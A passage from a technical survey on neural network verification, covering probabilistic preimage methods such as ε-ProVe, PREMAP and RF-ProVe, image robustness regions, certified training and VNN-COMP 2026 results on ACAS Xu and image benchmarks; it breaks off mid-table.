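The theorem also requires R to be greater than 1 − εᵈ. With R = 99.5% and five inputs, ε must be more than a third of each variable's range. k can then be at most 2, so the guaranteed coverage is zero. The coverage that ε-ProVe achieved on ACAS Xu is therefore a measured result, not one guaranteed by the theorem.

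### Results on ACAS Xu

On 32 networks that violate property 2, the safe boxes filled 95.2% to 99.6% of the region, and each map took 4 to 28 seconds to compute. To check these figures, Marzari and colleagues drew a million random inputs for each network and found that 97.2% to 99.85% of them were safe. The boxes missed at most 2.7% of the safe volume on any network.

The million samples took only about half a second per network, and on the three networks with exact counts, the estimates were within 0.06 percentage points of the exact safe share. Plain sampling is better for someone who only wants to know that share. ε-ProVe is useful because it also shows where the safe inputs are.

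For three networks that satisfy property 3, the method returned the whole region as a single safe box in 0.7 seconds. Reluplex had taken about 11 minutes per network on this property, but it proved that there were no counterexamples, while the evidence for the single box is 3,500 samples without a failure.

Marzari and colleagues also ran an exact counter on all 252 boxes that ε-ProVe had listed as safe for a small two-input network. Two boxes contained violations, which filled 0.031% of one and 0.049% of the other. Both figures are well within the permitted 0.5% (misprinted as 0.05% in the paper's appendix). The result supports ε-ProVe's guarantee but also shows that it is weaker than that of a sound verifier, which would not have declared either box safe.

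### Preimage bounds with a proof

Linear relaxation, which gives fast verifiers their bounds on outputs, can also give bounds on inputs. The margin in the earlier example was

m = 0.6 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 0.5)

for x between 0 and 1. Suppose that the user requires m to be at least 0.2. The inputs that meet this requirement run from 0 to 0.4. The method replaces the second ReLU with a straight line:

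- The upper line is 0.5x, so m is at most 0.6 − 0.5x. This is below 0.2 for every x above 0.8, so all the acceptable inputs lie between 0 and 0.8. This is an *outer* bound on the preimage.
- A lower line of zero means that m is at least 0.6 − x. Every x up to 0.4 is therefore acceptable. This is an *inner* bound, and here it happens to be exact.

A lower line with a slope of 0.5 would also be valid, but it would prove only the inputs from 0 to 0.3 safe. The choice of slope therefore matters as much here as in ordinary verification. Splitting the interval at 0.5 makes both bounds exact.

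A safety claim needs either an inner bound on the set of safe inputs or an outer bound on the set of unsafe ones, since every input outside the outer bound is safe. INVPROP, the method in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (2023), computes outer bounds. In one test, it bounded the set of states from which a simple moving object with a neural controller could reach an obstacle in up to ten steps. INVPROP's bound was 1.46 times the size of the true set, compared with 4,021 times for an earlier method, and took 18 seconds to compute instead of 43. INVPROP also ran on a network with 167,000 neurons and on inputs with 8,112 dimensions.

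PREMAP finds inner bounds by splitting the region and proving part of each piece safe. The bounds are valid whenever it stops, and running it longer improves coverage. An earlier version, in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023), described VerticalCAS preimages with 12 pieces on average, compared with 131 for the exact method. It took less than 20 seconds per network and was 564 times faster on average. Each piece comes with a proof, but PREMAP estimates coverage by random sampling, so an error in that estimate could make the map less complete than it seems but could not add an unsafe input.

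PREMAP2, from *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025), chooses splits better and tightens the bounds. It can handle convolutional networks, the usual type for images, and certify images against an attacker who changes a small patch.

### Fewer boxes

A map with thousands of boxes is hard to inspect or use in a fallback system. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in November 2025, designed RF-ProVe to describe a preimage with fewer boxes. The method labels 20,000 random inputs by whether the network gives the desired output. It then trains many *decision trees* on them, which divide the region into boxes by repeatedly splitting it in two at a value of one variable. Limiting a tree to five successive splits keeps the boxes large. RF-ProVe collects the boxes in which all the sampled inputs gave the desired output, tests each box on new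 random inputs, and discards any that fail.

The new samples are needed because a tree selects boxes with no failures among the original samples, and some boxes meet that condition by luck. In a simulated task in which an aircraft rejoins a formation, testing boxes on new samples reduced the share of the mapped volume that was wrong from 3.4% to 0.3%. However, RF-ProVe skips this test for a box that already contains enough of the original samples. The statistical guarantee strictly requires an independent check, and those samples don't provide one because the tree selected the box based on them.

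The four methods performed as follows on VerticalCAS, where the approximate ones aimed for 90% coverage:

| Method | Pieces | Coverage | Wrong inputs on the map | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 131 | 100% | none | 6,352 |
| PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | none | 12.8 |
| ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 |
| RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 |

These networks are much smaller than the ACAS Xu ones. On a problem this size, 12.8 seconds is a short wait for a proof, and RF-ProVe's map is no more compact than PREMAP's. The case for RF-ProVe is stronger on the formation task, where it covered 90% of the preimage with 136 boxes in 66 seconds. PREMAP had covered only 79% after 11 minutes and 1,002 pieces, and ε-ProVe ran into memory limits at 85% with 4,929 boxes.

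### Bounds on the probability of failure

Boetius and colleagues use branch and bound on boxes of inputs to compute lower and upper limits on the probability that a network violates a property. The lower limit is the total probability of the boxes proved unsafe, and the upper limit is 1 minus the total probability of the boxes proved safe. The program always works next on the undecided boxes with the most probability, since settling them narrows the range fastest. The limits are valid whenever the program stops.

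For property 2, with every input in the region equally likely, the results were:

| Network | Exact unsafe share | Range after 10 seconds | Range after 1 hour | Upper limit from ε-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N4,3 | 1.43% | 0.17% to 2.92% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 3.61%, after 65 seconds |
| N4,9 | 0.15% | 0% to 3.31% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.73%, after 20 seconds |
| N5,8 | 2.20% | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 4.52%, after 57 seconds |

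For the first and third networks, the program found an upper limit below ε-ProVe's within ten seconds. Its limit is certain, while ε-ProVe's holds with 99.9% confidence. The program was both faster and tighter in 13 of the 36 cases compared, so sampling remained competitive in many of them.

In another test, Boetius and colleagues measured the robustness of one ACAS Xu network. They chose 25 encounters, five for each advisory, and let the intruder's distance and angle vary by up to 5% of their ranges. For each encounter they bounded the probability of each of the five advisories, which made 125 problems. These took 21 seconds on average, with a median of 6 and a maximum of 209. An earlier tool, SpaceScanner, had a reported average of 33 minutes on a faster computer. The encounters were different because the original data are not public, but that is unlikely to explain a ninety-fold difference.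 The problems are fairly easy by current standards, since only two of the five inputs vary.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) describes a better way to choose the boxes. Halving a box often cuts through areas that are already uniformly safe. The new method samples the network, keeps mainly the samples whose outputs are close to the boundary between safe and unsafe, and uses a decision tree to place the cuts along that boundary. It then runs CROWN on every box and counts only those that CROWN proves safe or unsafe, so a misleading sample can slow the method but can't make the result wrong.

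They tested it on nine ACAS Xu networks with normally distributed inputs. (They describe property 2 as forbidding "clear of conflict" from being the best advisory, but the original forbids it from being the worst.)

| Method | Gap between upper and lower limits | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary-guided boxes | 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points | 47 to 386 |
| ProbStar, which tracks star sets with probabilities | 4.6 to 12.0 percentage points | 145 to 747 |
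| Basic branch and bound | no result | over 7,200 |

The new method used a GPU and ProbStar did not, but it was also faster on every network when neither ran in parallel. The runs in the third row always split the longest side of a box, while Boetius and colleagues used a better rule in their own experiments, so that row is not a fair test of their program.

A gap of several percentage points is wide for a safety-critical system. One network's probability of satisfying the property was between 92.4% and 99.2%, so its probability of failure could be from 0.8% to 7.6%. More inputs make the problem harder. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the gap was 8 to 65 percentage points. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and that a box barely touching the boundary may need many splits.

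### From volume to likelihood

Most of the percentages for ACAS Xu measure volume, which can be very different from the likelihood of failure in use. A network that is unsafe in 1% of a region could fail in 30% of real encounters or in none, depending on how many of them fall in that 1%. Ranking two networks by unsafe volume could therefore give a different order from ranking them by how often they fail in real encounters.

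The methods also work when inputs aren't equally likely. Boetius and colleagues' program accepts any distribution for which it can calculate the probability of a box, including normal distributions and *Bayesian networks*, which describe how variables depend on one another. They tested the program on networks that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, using a distribution fitted to US census data. It checked whether the predictions treated men and women similarly enough, and settled the question within an hour for up to seven input variables. PREMAP2 also supports unequal likelihoods. If a map consists of proved boxes, one can add the likelihoods afterwards by replacing each box's volume with its probability.

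This last step doesn't work for ε-ProVe's map. Its guarantee allows up to 0.5% of a box's volume to be unsafe, and that part could contain most of the encounters that fall in the box. To bound the probability of failure in a random encounter, the samples would have to come from the real distribution of encounters. The calculation for 1,000 safe samples would then give that bound directly.

The reply is mathematically sound, but someone still has to find the right input distribution. A proved bound on a probability is only as reliable as the distribution it assumes. That distribution is especially hard to model for a collision-avoidance system, because each advisory changes where the aircraft go next. Retraining the network to repair an unsafe region could therefore change how often encounters reach that region. A region with no unsafe inputs avoids the problem, since its probability of failure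 is zero under every distribution.

### Using unsafe regions to train a certificate

A map can be useful even if parts of it are wrong. In October 2026, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, used maps of unsafe regions to train *safety certificates*. A certificate is a second neural network, V, that marks out a set of states: those where V(x) ≤ 0. It must meet two conditions:

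- Every state in the set is safe.
- From every state in the set, the controller's next action leads to another state in the set.

If both hold, a system that starts in the set stays in it and remains safe indefinitely. A larger set is better because it gives the controller more room to operate.

The usual way to train a certificate is to search for violations with a gradient-guided attack, retrain on them, and run a complete verifier when the attack finds no more. The attack searches only near its starting points, so the verifier often finds a violation elsewhere and the slow cycle repeats. Clement and colleagues replaced the attack with a method based on RF-ProVe, which maps violations across the whole state space as a set of boxes. They sample from these boxes, check each sample exactly, and retrain on the real violations, so a box that includes harmless states only wastes some samples.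 The complete verifier still has to prove the final certificate, so the guarantee does not depend on the map.

The table gives the share of truly safe states that the certificate covered and the total time in seconds, averaged over three runs:

| Task | Coverage with attack | Coverage with map | Time with attack | Time with map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 96.9% | 97.4% | 219 | 108 |
| Wheeled robot | 94.3% | 94.6% | 5,793 | 1,287 |
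| Model racing car | none | 61.6% | over 9,000 | 1,729 |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 45.9% | 45.0% | 8,326 | 1,970 |
| Robot arm | 49.0% | 69.9% | 7,955 | 1,732 |

The map saved time on every task, but coverage improved clearly only for the robot arm and the racing car. For the pole on a cart, coverage fell slightly, by much less than the variation between runs. Clement and colleagues attribute this to the curved boundaries of the unsafe regions, which boxes fit poorly. On the robot arm, training with the map produced a verified certificate after about 2,100 rounds, while plain random sampling had not produced one after 5,000.

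They also used the racing car's certificate as a run-time guard. At each step, the guard predicts where the planned steering would take the car and switches to a backup controller if the car would leave the certified set. The car collided in all five simulated runs with obstacles when the guard was off and in none when it was on. The backup controller alone collided in four of the five, although the verifier had proved the certificate for that controller. The proof covers a simplified model of the car, with a corridor of constant width and no steering delay, whereas the simulation had a delay of 0.11 seconds and disturbances to the heading and the corridor. The guard could also brake, which the proof does not cover.

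## Which regions to check for images

An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so engineers can describe a region as ranges of distance, angle and speed. An MNIST image has 784 inputs, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, and the photographs in one benchmark described by Ladner and colleagues have 150,528. Nobody can set pixel limits that include every picture of a 1 and nothing else. DeepSafe searched for such regions by clustering, but none of its ten densest MNIST clusters was fully safe. Researchers have since tried several other ways to choose regions for images.

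### Why pixel distance is a poor guide

Two images with the same meaning can be far apart. If a sharp-edged digit moves one pixel to the side, some pixels change from black to white, and the L∞ distance is 1, the largest possible. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) measured this distance between every pair of MNIST images of the same digit. Even the closest pairs were well over 0.05 apart, which was the largest radius in the 2021 verification competition.

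A misclassified image can be much closer to a training image than a test image is. Geng and colleagues show a test image of a 1 and the training image nearest to it. The network reads an altered copy of that training image as an 8, although the copy is only 0.2 away from the original. The test image is farther away than that, so a safe ball around the training image cannot contain it.

A ball also lets every pixel vary independently, while changes in lighting, weather or camera position affect many pixels together. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) gives this as the reason balls describe realistic changes badly. A large enough ball would include those changes, but it would include so many other images that a verifier could rarely prove it safe.

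Proofs about balls cover almost none of the input space. A ball of radius 0.05 fills at most 0.1⁷⁸⁴, or 10⁻⁷⁸⁴, of the space of MNIST images, and balls around all 60,000 training images would together fill less than 10⁻⁷⁷⁹. Nearly all of that space is noise that no camera would produce, so counting the new, real images that fall inside regions already proved safe is more useful than measuring volume. Most papers instead report the share of test images for which a verifier can prove that a region around that same image is safe. This share can be high even if no new image falls inside any of the regions.

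### Balls and boxes around known images

The standard choice is still a small L∞ ball around a test image with a known label. The 2026 competition includes balls in which each CIFAR-10 pixel value can change by 2 or 8 of its 255 brightness steps. Such a region is easy to define and suits attacks that make tiny changes to an image. But brightening the whole image evenly by three steps puts it outside the smaller ball.

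The main weakness of balls around reference images is that they cover new images poorly. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that balls of radius 0.2 contained none of the MNIST test images. One could run the verifier on a ball around each new image as it arrives, but, as in the ACAS Xu robustness tests, a proof would not show that the network's answer is right.

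Another approach is to look for the largest region that a verifier can prove around an image. The simplest way is to increase the radius until the proof fails. A box with different limits for each pixel can be larger. Suppose that a verifier has shown that the margin is at least

0.6 − 5|a| − |b|,

where a and b are the changes to two pixels. If both pixels have the same limit, it can be at most 0.1, which gives a box with an area of 0.04. Limits of 0.06 for a and 0.3 for b give an area of 0.072, or 80% more, because the margin is less sensitive to b. With hundreds of pixels, such gains multiply. Even so, no safe box can extend past a counterexample, and counterexamples are often closer than the next real image.

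### Regions where every image is misclassified

Verifiers can also prove that every image in a region gets the same wrong label. This is stronger evidence of a fault than one adversarial image, which a little extra noise might turn back into a correct answer. Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced a method for finding these regions, called PARADE:

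1. It attacks a correctly classified image many times and draws a box around the adversarial images it finds.
2. A verifier computes a linear lower bound on the wrong label's margin over every other label in the box.
3. If the bound is positive throughout the box, every image in it is misclassified, and the search ends.
4. Otherwise, PARADE cuts away part of the area where the bound is negative and returns to step 2. It adjusts each pixel's limits separately and keeps their total width as large as it can.

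The cuts are deliberately cautious because bounds tighten as the box shrinks, and an area that looks doubtful in one round may be provable in the next.

On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the attack succeeded for 194 combinations of an image and a wrong label. PARADE found a proved region with more than 1,000 images for 193 of them. A simpler method, which shrinks every pixel's limits by the same amount, found one for 141. On the largest network, with about 62,000 neurons, PARADE's median region contained 10⁵⁷³ images and the simpler method's contained 10³⁸⁰. Both are a tiny fraction of the images the attack could produce. It could change each of the 3,072 values by about two brightness steps in either direction, which allows about 5³⁰⁷², or 10²¹⁴⁷, images.

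PARADE also works on combinations of changes such as rotation, scaling and contrast. Each region is a range of values for three or four settings, and PARADE proved a region in 356 of 392 cases.

Dimitrov and colleagues also tested how far one can trust regions found by sampling. An earlier method accepts a region if at least 90% of the images sampled from it are misclassified. It produced 24 regions, in which an average of 95.5% of sampled images were misclassified. Dimitrov and colleagues then sampled only the corner of each region nearest the original image, with sides a tenth as long as the region's. In 14 of the 24 corners, fewer than half of the samples were misclassified, and in nine of them none were. Regions with a high average therefore still contained large areas where the attack fails. PARADE's proofs rule this out, but its reliance on verifiers kept it from scaling to networks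 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

### Regions made by a generative model

*Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) uses a second network to define the region instead of limiting each pixel. This network, a *generative model*, takes an original image and a set of numbers called *latent variables*, and returns a changed version of the image, such as a slanted (sheared) digit or a foggy photograph. The region is a ball of latent values, which represents all the images the model produces from them.

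Wu and colleagues check such a region by joining the two networks, so that the generated image becomes the classifier's input. A verifier can then treat them as a single network in which only the latent variables vary.

The generative models end in *sigmoids*, S-shaped functions that keep each pixel between 0 and 1. The method encloses each sigmoid between two straight lines. If this leads to a false counterexample, it adds a bent line that rules the counterexample out and tries again. For one pair of MNIST networks, the method could prove an average largest radius of 0.157 for shear, compared with 0.104 using straight-line bounds alone. The largest provable region therefore depends on the verifier as well as the classifier.

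The table shows how many of 100 correctly classified test images the method could prove safe at three latent radii:

| Images | Change | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST | Scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| MNIST | Shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| MNIST | Rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because each generative model has its own scale. A latent radius of 0.1 may produce a barely visible slant in one model and a much stronger change in another. The figures also concern regions around known images, and Wu and colleagues do not report how many unseen images fall inside those regions.

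The main weakness is that the proof covers images the generative model can produce, not real ones. In the theory that Wu and colleagues rely on, a well-trained model can produce an image close to a real changed image, but not necessarily identical to it, so the real image may lie just outside the verified region. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also warns that the guarantee is only as good as the generative model. People can inspect a counterexample to judge whether the classifier or the generative model failed, but a proof gives them no example to inspect, as with DeepSafe's clusters.

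The keypoint-detection paper suggests letting users supply the changed images. The region then contains every blend of the original and these examples, such as the blends of a clear photograph with one of the same scene in fog. This gives users more control, but a blend of two real images may not look like a real image.

Generative models are now common in verification tests. The 2026 competition includes sheared digits and a simulated aircraft that steers along a taxiway using camera images. In the taxiing test, the inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two latent variables for the surroundings. The verifier then has to cover four inputs instead of a whole image, but the result depends on the generated images being realistic.

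### Ranges of camera movement

For some changes, geometry can replace the generative model. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, define a region by how far a camera moves or turns. If the scene is flat, like a road sign or a runway, and nothing blocks the view, an exact formula gives the new position of every point in the image. When the camera turns sideways by an angle ψ, for example, the pixel in column u takes its value from column

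c + f · tan(ψ + arctan((u − c)/f)),

where c is the centre column and f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 50, a turn of 5 degrees shifts the centre of the image by about 4.4 pixels, a large shift for a digit 28 pixels wide.

As the camera moves, each pixel's brightness follows a curve, and the verifier needs straight lines above and below it. The method first fits lines to a sample of points, then corrects them using a limit on how fast the brightness can change. For example, if the brightness is 0.2 at one angle and 0.3 at another 0.1 degrees away, and it can change by at most 2 per degree, then it can't exceed 0.35 in between. The method splits the range of angles until these bounds on brightness are tight enough, moves the lines to enclose the whole curve, and passes them to the verifier.

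On an MNIST network, the verifier proved 76% of test images safe for rotations of up to 1 degree, 25% for up to 5 degrees and none for up to 10. The results were worse in the most realistic test, which used a pilot-assistance classifier that detects whether the runway is visible. Durand and colleagues could certify only 16% of this classifier's test images for camera movements of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of 1 degree, but it had not been specially trained for robustness. They could not certify any images for networks that recognise traffic signs, though 178 of the 600 checks timed out, leaving those cases undecided.

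The method's main limit is that it assumes a flat scene, although the formula holds for any scene if the camera turns without changing position. The region also depends on what fills the edge of the picture when the camera turns towards something outside the original image. For turns of up to 2.5 degrees on CIFAR-10, the verifier proved 34% of images safe with black edges and 42% with edges copied from the image.

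MetaRoom, a benchmark in the 2026 competition, avoids the flat-scene assumption by using detailed 3D scans of rooms. However, its ranges are tiny. Ladner and colleagues give examples of 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025 degrees.

### Patterns of active neurons

Geng and colleagues (2022) chose regions by which ReLUs an image activates, since images of the same digit may differ in their pixels and still activate many of the same ReLUs. The DeepSafe paper had proposed a similar idea, clustering the values in a later layer.

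To find the pattern for a digit, the method runs the network on all training images of that digit. With a threshold of 99%, a ReLU must be active if it was active for at least 99% of the images, and inactive if it was active for at most 1%. The other ReLUs can be in either state. The region contains every possible input that follows the pattern, however far it is from any training image. A verifier then checks whether the network gives all of these inputs the right label. The pattern makes the proof easier because the verifier doesn't have to split a ReLU whose state is fixed.

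The main test used an MNIST network with four layers of 256 ReLUs. With the 99% threshold, the verifier proved that every input following the pattern for 1 gets the label 1. This single region contained 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%, and no images of other digits. Balls around the training images contained none of the 1,135 test images.

The threshold controls a trade-off. The table adds up the results for all ten digits over the 10,000 test images:

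| Threshold | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Images that follow another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9,749 | 208 |
| 99% | 7,815 | 24 |
| 95% | 2,924 | 1 |
| 90% | 778 | 0 |

A lower threshold fixes more ReLUs, which makes the region smaller and easier to verify. At a threshold of 100%, the patterns were so loose that some inputs could match those of two digits.

The 2024 paper improves coverage by removing ReLUs that the proof does not need. It frees one at a time, runs the verifier again, and keeps the change if the proof still holds:

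| Digit | ReLUs in the pattern | Test images covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 751 reduced to 480 | 71.5%, raised to 98.8% |
| 1 | 745 reduced to 491 | 70.1%, raised to 98.6% |
| 4 | 712 reduced to 506 | 75.2%, raised to 97.5% |

The starting figure for the digit 1 is lower than the 84% in the earlier paper, although the network and threshold appear to be the same. The procedure needs more than 700 verifier runs per digit. A faster version that frees ReLUs in random groups needs about 30 runs and covers around 93%.

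These are by far the highest figures for unseen images. A run-time guard could use the proved patterns to accept most images, which would not have been possible with DeepSafe's clusters. It would only have to run the network once to check whether a new image follows a proved pattern.

But even a proof that covers many images is limited evidence that the labels are right, because the region comes from the network's own behaviour. If the network has learned to treat any thin vertical mark as a 1, a picture of a fence post could follow the pattern, and the proof would count the label 1 as correct. When the region is a ball around a photograph, a person can at least look at the photograph and judge the label. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) argues that its specifications, unlike neuron patterns, carry over to other networks and that people can check them against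 what they know about the task.

Larger image networks are also hard to verify. On a CIFAR-10 network with 2,568 ReLUs, Geng and colleagues (2022) had to combine activation patterns with balls. With a radius of 0.12, they proved three of seven images safe, each against only one wrong label. In 2024 they estimated patterns for VGG-19, a large photograph classifier, but no verifier could check them. The patterns rejected every adversarial image in their tests, which is encouraging but doesn't rule out adversarial images that the patterns would accept. Research on properties based on neuron activations continues, for example in *Prophecy* (2025).

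### Training networks to be provable

All these methods leave the network unchanged, whereas *certified training* adjusts its weights so that a verifier can prove more regions safe. It computes a lower bound on the margin over a whole ball around each training image, often with interval arithmetic, and changes the weights to raise that bound. Ordinary training improves only the scores on the training images themselves, and *adversarial training* improves the scores on altered versions that an attack has found.

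The earlier one-input network shows why this helps. Its margin was

m = 0.6 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 0.5)

for x between 0 and 1. The smallest true margin was 0.1, but interval arithmetic gave a bound of −0.4. If training halves the weight of the first ReLU, the bound becomes 0.6 − 0.5 + 0 = 0.1, and the simplest verifier can prove the region safe without splitting it. The true margin improves as well, to at least 0.35.

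The network now reacts less to x, but that reaction may be needed elsewhere to tell two labels apart. Training for larger balls restricts the network more. Ladner and colleagues describe two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, both trained with recent certified training methods. The one trained for changes of 2 brightness steps classifies 83.5% of test images correctly, and the one trained for 8 steps classifies 57.2% correctly. For each network, the share of images with a proof is smaller than the share classified correctly.

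Looser bounds restrict the network more than necessary, so some researchers train with tighter ones. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the verifier CORA, which can train networks with *zonotopes*, symmetric polytopes that can represent how two values depend on each other. Separate intervals ignore this dependence.

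When a generative model defines the region, training the classifier on that model's images can make safety easier to prove with little loss of accuracy. In an MNIST test by Wu and colleagues, this raised the share of images proved safe at a latent radius of 0.1 from 62.4% to 86.6%. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 97.9% to 97.2%.

Robustness to one kind of change doesn't necessarily carry over to another. Durand and colleagues found that even adversarially trained networks could be highly vulnerable to camera movement. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (August 2026) instead uses sets of inputs to train robots that act on camera images. Its tests allow the camera to shift and turn in all three dimensions, but they use randomly drawn positions, so the guarantee is probabilistic.

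## What verifiers can settle in 2026, and how far their verdicts can be trusted

Since 2020, developers of verifiers have compared their tools in the yearly International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). The organisers run every tool on rented cloud machines of equal cost. In 2026 the leading tools settled each standard ACAS Xu problem within two minutes, but left many image problems open. Across all the tools, the organisers counted more than 1,100 answers as incorrect.

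### How the competition works

An *instance* is one network, one property and one time limit, and a *benchmark* is a set of related instances. The main track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances in total, and an extended track had six more benchmarks with 245 instances in total. The time limits within a benchmark normally add up to six hours at most, so a tool usually has between 20 seconds and a few minutes for each instance.

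A right answer earns 10 points, a wrong one costs 150, and a timeout or "unknown" scores zero. If a tool guesses and is right with probability p, it gains on average only if

10p − 150(1 − p) > 0,

which requires p to be above 93.75%. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100. Some of the 2026 results for the main track were:

| Tool | Score (maximum 2,400) | Instances settled | Incorrect answers |
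|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |

For most instances, nobody knows the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, the organisers accept a sat answer if the tool that gave it supplies a valid counterexample. A false proof therefore counts as correct unless another tool finds a counterexample, in which case the tool that gave the proof loses points.

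### Every standard ACAS Xu problem has an answer

The ACAS Xu benchmark uses the ten properties that Katz and colleagues wrote in 2017. It applies the first four to all 45 networks and each of the others to one network, which makes 186 instances. α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck each settled all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. The property holds in 139 instances and fails in 47.

The first 45 instances in the published running times appear, from their order and verdicts, to be the checks of property 1. PyRAT took 1.1 to 2.8 seconds on each. In 2017, Reluplex averaged about 2 hours and 40 minutes per proof of this property and timed out on four networks, though it ran on older hardware.

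Most of the 47 failures concern property 2, which was stricter than the system needed, so not all of them are dangerous errors. Each of the 139 proofs covers only a single run of a network, so it doesn't rule out collisions like those that Bak and Tran found.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant, runs an attack to look for counterexamples and then computes linear bounds for the whole region. Without any splitting, it settled 92 of the 186 instances (49.5%). It found 38 of the 47 violations but only 54 of the 139 proofs, so splitting helps mainly with proving properties here.

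SobolBox, which estimates output ranges by sampling, answered 157 instances correctly and none incorrectly. These included 115 unsat answers, none of which was a proof, so a good benchmark score doesn't show that a method is sound.

Kaulen and colleagues reported that three tools settled all 186 instances in 2025, so the benchmark no longer distinguishes the best tools. It can still reveal problems in new versions of them. NeuralSAT and nnenum both had perfect results in 2025, but in 2026 each earned no points on three of the violations.

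### Comparing two runs, or two networks

Two new ACAS Xu benchmarks in the extended track contain properties that involve more than one run of a network. Ladner and colleagues published the results before they received descriptions of these benchmarks, so their report doesn't give the exact properties, but the general form of each is clear enough to explain.

*Monotonicity* means that a larger input never produces a smaller output. For ACAS Xu, one might require that moving the intruder further away, with everything else fixed, never makes the score for "clear of conflict" worse. In symbols, if x and x′ are equal except that xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ, then

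f(x) ≤ f(x′),

where f is the chosen score, with its sign reversed if lower is better. A counterexample is a pair of inputs, and the verifier has to analyse two copies of the network, with 600 ReLUs instead of 300.

Four tools found counterexamples to all 50 monotonicity properties, and CORA found them for 47. Monotonicity is a very strict requirement, so these failures may not be serious. If a score rises from 10 to 50 as the distance grows but dips by 0.001 along the way, the property fails. Training a network to imitate a table doesn't prevent small dips, and the table itself may not be monotonic. The counts don't show how large the reversals were.

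The other benchmark, "isomorphic ACAS Xu", compares networks with one another. It relies on a new version of the language in which the competition's properties are written. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes how a property in this version can refer to several networks and declare one equal or isomorphic to another. Isomorphic networks normally have the same structure but may have different weights. The benchmark uses 50 networks, five more than the original ACAS Xu set, so some must be new or altered.

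Such comparisons are useful when engineers retrain or compress a verified network. Suppose a verifier proves that each of the new network's scores stays within ε of the old network's corresponding score throughout a region. The new network then gives the same label wherever the old network's winning margin is greater than 2ε, by the earlier argument about global robustness. If the old network's safety proof established a margin greater than 2ε throughout the region, it also holds for the new network.

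To bound the difference between two networks' scores tightly, a verifier has to track how both scores depend on the same input, rather than bound each network separately. If a score ranges from 0 to 10 over the region and the second network is an exact copy of the first, separate bounds allow a difference of 10, although the true difference is zero.

With about 100 seconds per instance, α,β-CROWN settled all 50 instances, proving that the property held in 46 and finding violations in the other four. PyRAT proved 40 instances but found none of the violations. Vibecheck settled 38 instances and CORA settled 32.

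Until the new language, users had to merge the networks into one file before verifying them. Roy and colleagues object that the merged file is not what runs in practice, and that merging stops a verifier from sharing bounds between copies of the same network.

### Images remain harder

Image benchmarks still leave many instances undecided. The table gives the best tool's results for 2026, with α,β-CROWN's share from 2025 for comparison:

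| Benchmark | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided | Settled in 2026 | Settled in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 127 | 33 | 40 | 80.0% | 64.5% |
| TinyImageNet (photographs, 200 classes) | 139 | 39 | 22 | 89.0% | 87.5% |
| Hard certified-training set | 27 | 11 | 22 | 63.3% | new in 2026 |
| VGG16 (138 million parameters) | 18 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
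| Traffic signs | 0 | 36 | 9 | 80.0% | 95.6% |

Vibecheck had the best result on TinyImageNet, one instance ahead of α,β-CROWN, which led or tied on the other benchmarks. The comparison between years is rough because the instances changed. For example, one VGG16 property failed in 2025 and none did in 2026. The gain on CIFAR-100 is large enough to suggest that the verifiers improved, but some of it could come from easier images.

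An image counts as settled if a verifier either proves it safe or finds a counterexample, so these percentages do not measure how robust the networks are. On the traffic signs, no verifier proved a single image safe in either year. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks also exclude images that plain CROWN could already prove safe, so verifiers would settle a higher share of all images than of the benchmark images.

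The hard certified-training set comes from six networks whose training had already made them easier to verify. Its developer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each image. *Certified accuracy* is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves the surrounding ball safe. The results for the four CIFAR-10 networks were:

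| Radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2/255 | Wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
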